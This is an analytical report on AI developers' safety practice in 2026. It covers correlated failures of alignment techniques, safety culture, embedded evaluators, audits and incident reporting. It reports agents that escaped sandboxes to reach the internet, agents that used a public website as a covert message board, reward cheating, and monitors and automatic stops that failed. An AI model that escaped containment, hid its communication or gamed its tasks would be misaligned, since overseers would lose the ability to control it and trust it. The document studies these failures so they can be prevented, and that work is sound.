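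OpenAI also had three events that seem unrelated: a broken spreadsheet task in May, a hacking evaluation in July and a puzzle about a blogger's identity in September. In each one, an agent that could not finish its assigned task looked for a way to get online, a pattern an investigator would miss by treating the events as three separate bugs.

Haunschild and Sullivan also warn that blaming a person hinders learning, partly because the organisation assumes that dismissing that person solved the problem. They found fewer pilot errors at airlines with varied experience, but could not tell whether pilots had improved or investigators had become less quick to blame them.

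The paper offers only indirect evidence that airlines learn from their competitors' crashes. Airlines with many types of aircraft, chiefly the large carriers, became safer as the industry accumulated experience, while airlines with simpler fleets did not. The evidence is indirect because industry experience was measured by total miles flown, which also rose as aircraft and regulations improved. The paper opens with an example of an airline failing to learn from another. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended a change to part of the aircraft in 1995 and that Air France had not made it.

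The AI cases suggest why some outside warnings are effective. Anthropic searched for the outcome rather than for OpenAI's software flaw, and found an entirely different fault. It did not have OpenAI's flaw, so a search for that alone would have found nothing. Irregular then went through its own logs because a customer had told it specifically what to look for.

Another firm's failure is therefore most useful when it is described in enough detail to search for, when the firm that hears about it looks for the same result, however it might arise, and when whoever finds something has the authority to act. The last condition was missing at Davis-Besse, whose owner knew about the cracks at Oconee and which part of the reactor to inspect, but was allowed to delay the inspection.

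### Shared training methods

Besides sharing a contractor, frontier developers build models in broadly the same way and use many of the same methods to control the models' behaviour.

Developers often rely on defence in depth, using several protections in the hope that one will hold when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask what happens if those protections fail under the same conditions. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, this happens 10 per cent of the time, so nine of the protections add nothing.

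Partial correlation is nearly as bad. If three independent protections each fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 per cent. Adding a 5 per cent chance of a condition that defeats all three at once raises this to about 5.1 per cent, some fifty times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared condition, so improving any one protection would hardly help.

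The paper compares seven techniques for making models behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* has another model do the rating, guided by written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.

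According to Dung and Mai, five conditions could make all three techniques fail. The first is a very large or sudden jump in capability, and the second is a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. The third is that judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it, and the fourth is a model that behaves well in training but differently elsewhere. The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments, a model that had learned to cheat on tasks also gave advice about biological weapons.

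Other techniques have different weaknesses. In *debate*, two models argue before a human judge. This might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, but it could fail if the debaters collude. *Representation engineering* changes a model's internal activity directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone judging answers, but a deceptive model might be able to get around it. Dung and Mai think the two would complement each other if developers can combine them, but nobody has shown that they can. *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, avoids many of the shared conditions but would probably be less capable for the foreseeable future.

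This lost performance is part of what researchers call a safety tax, meaning what a developer gives up to make a system safe. Dung and Mai expect private developers to be unwilling to accept a high safety tax because they might fall behind. The two common causes, competition and shared training methods, are then connected. Competition pushes every firm towards the techniques with the lowest safety tax, and those techniques happen to have nearly the same weaknesses.

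The analysis is theoretical, and the authors call it exploratory. They assess each technique by judgement, not measurement, and their list of conditions is incomplete. They compare techniques rather than firms. They leave out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, although they consider these promising as additional layers because they work so differently from the techniques compared.

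The Anthropic case gives some reason to doubt that those layers are independent. Anthropic's older monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, so it repeated the model's mistake in judgement and flagged almost nothing in the Mythos 5 run. Controls that don't depend on what the model writes, such as a block on network traffic, should share fewer of its errors. But they can still fail at several firms at once if the same contractor configures them.

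### Staff who change firms, and the race between firms

People also carry habits from one developer to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions on an employee it had recruited from OpenAI. This movement could spread the same blind spots across the industry, or it could just as easily spread good practice. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more. A researcher could check whether firms that exchange many staff also have more similar incidents, but with so few developers the result would be unreliable.

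People who have worked at more than one firm can compare them from the inside. Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In posts on X, quoted in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, he wrote that both companies "are gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. He told NPR that systems were improving very quickly, that researchers did not yet know how to control them safely, and that nobody knew whether they would find out in time if the race continued.

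He combines two explanations. The problem is unsolved, and competition takes away the time people might use to solve it. He gives little support to the idea that customers could protect themselves by switching between the two companies.

Coxon's evidence is limited because he gave an overall verdict and, in what NPR quotes, did not describe particular decisions at either firm. Two companies can both be irresponsible by his standard and still differ a lot in how quickly they would notice a breach. His main fear is also about a future system that humans cannot control, which is very different from an internet connection that nobody tested. Like others who resign in protest, he may not be typical of the staff. Neither company responded to NPR's requests for comment.

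The heads of the two companies then said something close to what Coxon had said about the race. Within days of his posts, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on how fast they advance, and cooperation between countries. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had joined Amodei's call and that OpenAI would delay its plan to sell shares to the public.

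The shared-pressure explanation is somewhat more credible when rivals agree that they are moving too fast, because neither gains an obvious advantage over the other by admitting it. But the explanation also benefits them. A chief executive who attributes risk to the race has less to answer for personally, and a slowdown agreed among today's leading developers could help them keep their lead. The delay to OpenAI's share sale may matter more than the statement, because a public listing would give the company another deadline to meet every quarter if the earnings study applies to AI.

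An executive who sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown could reasonably argue that firms can already slow down alone. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic suspended its external cyber evaluations, without waiting for a competitor to do the same. On this view, a firm that is not ready should delay its own model, but firms that are ready have no reason to wait. The pauses came after the incidents, however, which weakens this argument because they provide little evidence about whether a firm would stop in response to a warning alone.

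Some of the cases also count against competition as a general explanation. The UK AI Security Institute had no rival to beat, and xAI's competitors kept limits on images of real people that xAI did not. Coxon wrote that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made an agreement between American developers more viable. If one is ever signed and enforced, it will make it possible to test the explanation, because the same leaders will be doing the same work under less pressure.

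### Could safety grades have predicted the incidents?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, gives developers letter grades for safety. If a firm's culture and policies protect it from incidents, firms with better grades should have fewer of them.

The breaches of 2026 cannot confirm this, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had at least one. No ranking of the four could have separated the firms that would have a breach from those that would not. Adding a fifth firm without a breach would barely improve the test, because that firm would have a one in five chance of holding the top grade even if the grades were meaningless.

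Counting each firm's incidents, rather than recording only whether it had any, does not solve the problem, because the firms may have run very different numbers of tests. A grader would probably reward extensive testing, so a firm with a high grade could have more incidents even if the grade reflected real care.

Uneven disclosure further distorts the count. NPR reports that outside researchers investigated what was probably another group of OpenAI's agents, which had used a German website as a message board from May onwards. The researchers wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about this and never disclosed it. A California law requires companies to report critical incidents, but its threshold is so high that OpenAI's incidents did not meet it. Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, which works on the safety of advanced AI, told NPR that the public was relying on developers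 to look thoroughly and report honestly, and that recent incidents showed they were doing neither. High grades for openness will therefore tend to go to firms with longer public lists of failures.

A fairer test would be whether grades predict what firms do after a breach. In 2026 the four developers took between a day and about seven weeks to disclose their breaches, and a grader could try to forecast the order next time. Even a perfect forecast would be modest evidence, because four firms can be ordered in 24 ways and a random guess would be right about 4 per cent of the time. The delays are also not fully comparable, because OpenAI's victim had already gone public.

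## Separating safety practice from company culture

People who grade AI developers on safety are partly trying to judge how staff think about risk, which outsiders can hardly observe. Outsiders can more easily check whether staff took a specific action, such as testing a sandbox before a run. If enough of safety consists of such actions, a regulator could require them of every developer, and the character of each firm's leaders would matter less.

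### Culture and practice

The psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), defined a group's culture as the basic assumptions its members learned while solving problems together. These worked well enough that people stopped questioning them and taught them to newcomers. Schein distinguished these assumptions from what a visitor can see and from the values that leaders announce. A company might put up posters about speaking out, and its chief executive might praise candour, but if staff have learned that nobody who delays a launch gets promoted, that lesson is the culture in Schein's sense.

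The nuclear industry uses *safety culture* more narrowly. The term spread after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and in 1991 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety the overriding priority it deserves. By this definition, only some organisations have a safety culture, although all have a culture in Schein's sense.

A *safety practice* is a specified action with an owner, a trigger and a record that an outsider can check. For example, before each evaluation, the engineer who set up the sandbox tries to load a public web page from inside it and saves the result. An instruction to "take sandbox security seriously" is not a safety practice because it lacks these elements.

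We can test how far a safety measure depends on a firm's culture by asking whether it would still work if the firm's leaders were indifferent, rushed or replaced. Indifferent leaders won't pay to fix it, rushed leaders look for exceptions, and new leaders may not know why it exists.

### Five measures put to the test

An automatic stop ends a run when a monitor detects something on a fixed list, such as a connection to an unknown address. While it works, it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. But it needs upkeep, as OpenAI found when its stop failed on September 20, so engineers have to trigger it on purpose from time to time. A fault that appears at a random moment will go unnoticed for about three and a half days on average if they test the stop every week, and about six months if they test it once a year. Indifferent leaders might let the tests lapse, and rushed ones might make the stop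 less sensitive after a few false alarms. An outsider could detect both if the firm logged every test and every change of settings.

Checking that test tasks are solvable depends even less on culture. Whoever writes a task also supplies a working solution, and software runs it in the model's own sandbox before admitting the task to the evaluation. The sandbox must be the same because a task that is solvable in principle may be impossible there. In OpenAI's spreadsheet task, for example, the agent could not open the documents. The check cannot cover tasks nobody has done before, which developers also want to test, because there is no solution to supply. A firm could run those tasks under tighter network controls, but somebody would have to decide how many exceptions to allow.

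Reviewing training environments takes more judgement. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct alarms, and a rule telling them to look at every alarm would not have prevented this. Software that keeps each environment out of training until a reviewer approves it would help. Suppose engineers build 80 environments a day and staff can properly review 50. The backlog would grow by 30 a day, and managers would have to hire reviewers or accept a delay. Rushed managers could still press reviewers to approve faster. An auditor could test for this by slipping environments with known flaws into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

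A written right to halt a run is easy to adopt but unreliable by itself, because staff may not use it if the last person who did so suffered for it. Kroll and colleagues point out that permission to raise a concern does not prevent the bad outcome. They think prevention depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, instead of debating it each time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts makes that commitment on paper. Outsiders could count how often staff have halted runs, but a year with no halts might mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to halt one. They would learn more from what happened to the careers of staff who halted runs.

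Outside investigations of a company continue under new leaders only if those leaders cannot refuse them. The NTSB did not need Uber's permission to investigate the crash in Tempe, but METR could examine only the period that OpenAI allowed.

A good practice can work from day to day without anyone caring about it, but somebody has to maintain it, pay for it and refuse exceptions. Kroll and colleagues give the example of SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up to assure the quality of submarine hulls. Since then, the Navy has lost only one submarine in an accident, the USS *Scorpion*. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's recent overhaul to get it back into service faster.

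### What happened when hospitals copied a checklist

Surgeons have tested on a large scale whether a safety practice still works when other organisations adopt it. Teams using the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and confirm such things as the patient's identity and the number of sponges used.

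*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a surgical checklist. It compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

Ontario later encouraged its hospitals to use such checklists by requiring them to report their use publicly. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death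 ran from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise, so the checklist may have helped a little in Ontario, but it almost certainly did not halve deaths.

One explanation is that staff used the checklist poorly. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but they were reporting on themselves, and a team can tick every box without listening to the answers. Even in the eight hospitals, where local researchers trained the staff and collected data, the share of patients who received all six basic safety steps the researchers tracked rose only from 34 to 57 per cent.

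The other explanation is study design. Neither study compared its hospitals with others that carried on without a checklist. At the eight hospitals, any other improvement during the study would have looked like an effect of the checklist, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were watching. The result there also rests on fewer than 100 deaths. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement, and three months may have been too short for teams to learn a new routine.

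If Ontario's teams used the checklist badly, it lost its effect when it moved to hospitals without the same commitment. If the first study overestimated the benefit, the checklist may have worked about equally well in both places. The two studies cannot show which explanation is right.

A regulator that requires a signed form can receive one even if nobody did the safety check. AI developers have an advantage over surgeons because software can block an evaluation from starting until the sandbox has passed its test, whereas a checklist cannot physically stop a surgeon from cutting. A network log produced automatically by the test is also better evidence than a form filled in afterwards.

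### Can rules work without the culture?

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and drafted much of the framework it uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarises his argument that this approach makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable.

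Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson as saying that AI companies urgently need to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that new science is urgently needed to ensure models make safe choices when nobody is looking. In a passage that Mowshowitz reprints, Robinson says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft fly safely or running reactors without a meltdown.

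Robinson's two demands address different parts of the problem. A safety engineer from a nuclear plant would probably ask when somebody last tested the automatic stop, but could not explain how to train a model that never looks for a way to escape. Robinson accepts this, and said on *The Ezra Klein Show* that alignment is a science problem and not an engineering one, because "we don't know how". He therefore attributes the models' behaviour to the difficulty of the task, and the weak defences around them to organisational failures. On this view, hiring safety engineers would have prevented some of the summer's damage, but it would not make far more capable models safe.

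OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. It did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but a firm that pauses whenever it finds a problem can still be relying on trial and error. Robinson wants to build in more redundancy beforehand. Tom's Hardware reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for this, but found it nearly impossible because the company moved so fast. He now believes stronger incentives must come from outside.

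Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, conceded that the core of Robinson's critique was "substantial and correct". In the response that Mowshowitz quotes, Achiam agreed that professional safety engineering is not well enough established in AI. He argued that organisational practices that worked a year earlier, for the models of 2025, are no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. His view of the earlier practices is generous, since OpenAI released a sycophantic model in April 2025 after its testers said that something felt off.

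In another exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee who now promotes independent audits of AI companies, regrets having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told him not to, because the process had been a great success and would deserve the credit if it had now taught people that further scaling was too dangerous. Brundage answered that firms should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but that releasing a model with known flaws teaches them little. Developers could apply this distinction by listing a model's known flaws before each release and saying what they expect to learn by releasing it anyway.

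Mowshowitz doubts that any set of practices can be enough. He argues that without a strong safety culture there is no hope, because people determined to game a rule will find a way. He credits Anthropic with working hard on its culture and says conversations with its technical staff can be very different from those at other developers. But he has also met employees there who expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. That attitude resembles one Cook and Woods found among workers who dismissed a fire at another plant, although private conversations cannot show how common it is at Anthropic. Mowshowitz adds that even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for AI systems much more intelligent than people.

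His argument about gaming is most convincing where someone is determined to evade a rule. In most of the 2026 incidents, people seem to have neglected a control, misunderstood it or never written it down. A rule that requires firms to test their sandboxes would help a firm that forgets because it is busy, even if a dishonest firm could fake the result.

Kroll and colleagues agree that culture matters but warn against treating it as something a company can install. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system. In their account, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and it determines which safety actions people see as legitimate but does not carry them out.

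They apply the same warning to the common advice to appoint an internal critic. In experiments, a designated devil's advocate has had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or when colleagues regarded it as a formality. A useful critic needs independence, relevant information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. A company can write much of this into a job description and a contract, so some practices can help create the conditions for a better culture.

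Kroll and colleagues disagree with Mowshowitz about the main danger because they reject the focus on hypothetical future AI, which is what worries him. Both doubt that a list of rules can make a company safe, and neither offers a reliable way to change the culture of a company whose leaders do not want to change it.

### What outsiders can enforce

Developers and governments are trying several ways to put pressure on such leaders from outside.

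| Instrument | What it checks | Who can override or limit it | Status in December 2026 | What still depends on culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case before a training run | Whether there are good reasons to think the run is safe | The developer | OpenAI writes its own | Whether staff look for flaws in their own argument |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, training records and monitoring | The developer, through access and redactions | Voluntary, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Whether employees speak freely |
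| Third-party audit | A firm's claims and practices, against a standard | The developer, if it chooses the auditor and the scope | Pledged in the White House accord; required by an Illinois law | Whether managers act on the findings |
| Incident reporting | What happened, after the event | The developer, which first decides whether an event qualifies | Required in California and the European Union for serious cases | Whether anyone looks for incidents |
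| Whistleblower protection | What staff know and managers have not disclosed | The employer can dispute a claim; a court decides | California protects some safety staff | Whether people dare to use it |
| Independent investigation | Why people acted as they did | The developer, unless investigators can compel evidence | By agreement at Anthropic; California is suing OpenAI | Whether people kept honest records |

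### Safety cases

A safety case, which Kroll and colleagues call an assurance case, can name who makes, challenges, judges and revises each of its claims. A simple case for a training run might include the claims that the sandbox blocks internet access, that a monitor would detect an escape and that the automatic stop would then end the run.

Writing this down shows which claims matter most. Suppose that the sandbox, the monitor and the stop each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing. An escape then continues unchecked only if the sandbox fails and either the monitor or the stop also fails, which happens in about 0.5 per cent of runs. If nobody has tested the stop and it works only half the time, the figure rises to about 2.6 per cent. On September 20 OpenAI's monitor worked, but its sandbox and its stop did not.

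An organisation that writes, judges and approves its own safety case can easily convince itself that the case is sound. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is a partial remedy. Apollo will examine four claims about what OpenAI calls *subversion*, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, demanding tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's announced role is to assess these claims and publish its conclusions, not to approve or stop a run.

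### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model, and concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees.

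Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to separating safety practice from company culture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

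Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

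Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. This is a good reason to use evaluators whom both sides trust. This arrangement also gives the company a lot of influence, because it picks the evaluators and decides what counts as sensitive. Earlier in October, according to Reuters reporting summarised by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

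OpenAI announced its own scheme on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A further assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitors work.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations on site for six weeks, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
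- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four is responsible for examining how OpenAI's managers respond to warnings, the weakest part of the company's record in May and June.

The rules on talking to employees make that question even harder to answer. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a manager ignored an alert. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

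Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and objected that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager may therefore stay silent. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

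Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that OpenAI's scheme does not meet that promise. Apollo accepted the narrower terms seven weeks after arguing that evaluators needed full access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. This is a sensible minimum, because readers can judge a limited report fairly only if they know what the evaluators could not see.

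Apollo's experience also shows how much depends on the developer's consent. An evaluator that refuses poor terms may get no access, but accepting them may make the company look more open than it is. A new chief executive at either developer could end its voluntary scheme, so neither scheme fully passes the test of surviving a change of leaders.

### Audits

An audit can cover the whole company instead of one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with published standards. The auditors would interview staff and read governance records as well as test models. They could then check whether a policy includes a right to halt a run, whether staff know about it and whether anyone has used it.

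The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine more of the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technical and organisational means to provide the top two levels.

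A finding can also go out of date within days, for instance when a developer changes a model or its network settings. Under the proposal, each finding would therefore come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse when one of them stops being true. Governance and safety culture change more slowly, so auditors could examine them in depth at intervals.

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become box-ticking, as the surgical checklist may have in Ontario. They want companies to disclose financial ties to their auditors, and they want a waiting period before staff move between the two. They also propose standard contracts, to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain from more demand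 for audits, although these restrictions would also apply to them.

OpenAI has presented its four assessments as partly fulfilling the promise of outside scrutiny it made in the voluntary White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer can therefore satisfy a general promise with a scheme whose scope it helped to choose. Illinois has passed a law requiring third-party audits, and a legal requirement is harder to abandon than a voluntary promise when leaders change or a deadline approaches. But even when an audit is compulsory, managers still decide what to do about most of its findings, as INPO's inspectors learned at Peach Bottom.

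### Reports, whistleblowers and investigations

Incident reports are useful only if they contain enough information to identify a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs that include the agent's chain of thought, system documentation, and details of the tools the agent used, and make them all available to investigators on request. Investigators using the framework look for causes in the system's design, the circumstances in which the agent worked, and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement.

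Investigators would need more to explain an organisational failure. One aviation classification of accident causes includes poor supervision and the influence of the wider organisation, but the framework for agents has no separate category for either. Its logs could show when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet and what they were trying to do, but not who saw the alert on June 27 or why the on-call staff advised letting the run continue. A developer could record those facts too by having responders note each alert, their decision and the reason for it.

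Reporting duties also work only if somebody finds the incident. Anthropic could not have reported its January breach before August, because nobody there knew about it. A law could require developers to search their records regularly, but a firm that does not want to find anything could comply with a careless search.

Employees may know things that are not in the records. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids developers from punishing staff who manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It protects reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, but does not protect conversations with journalists or outside researchers in the same way. Many ordinary lapses would also not be serious enough to qualify. An engineer who notices an open connection in a sandbox may doubt that it counts as a catastrophic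 danger, even though such a connection led to the breaches at Anthropic. The dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI, whatever the true reason, may also discourage people who have a legal right to speak.

An independent investigation could establish who received a warning and what they did next, but the AI industry has no equivalent of the NTSB. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can ask employees who was supposed to read the network logs, but it cannot compel them to answer.

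California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI may defeat them or settle before much evidence becomes public. But the state can seek internal emails and testimony under oath, which none of OpenAI's assessors could demand. If the state wins, a judge could more easily order OpenAI to test its automatic stop every week and keep the results than order it to adopt a better culture.
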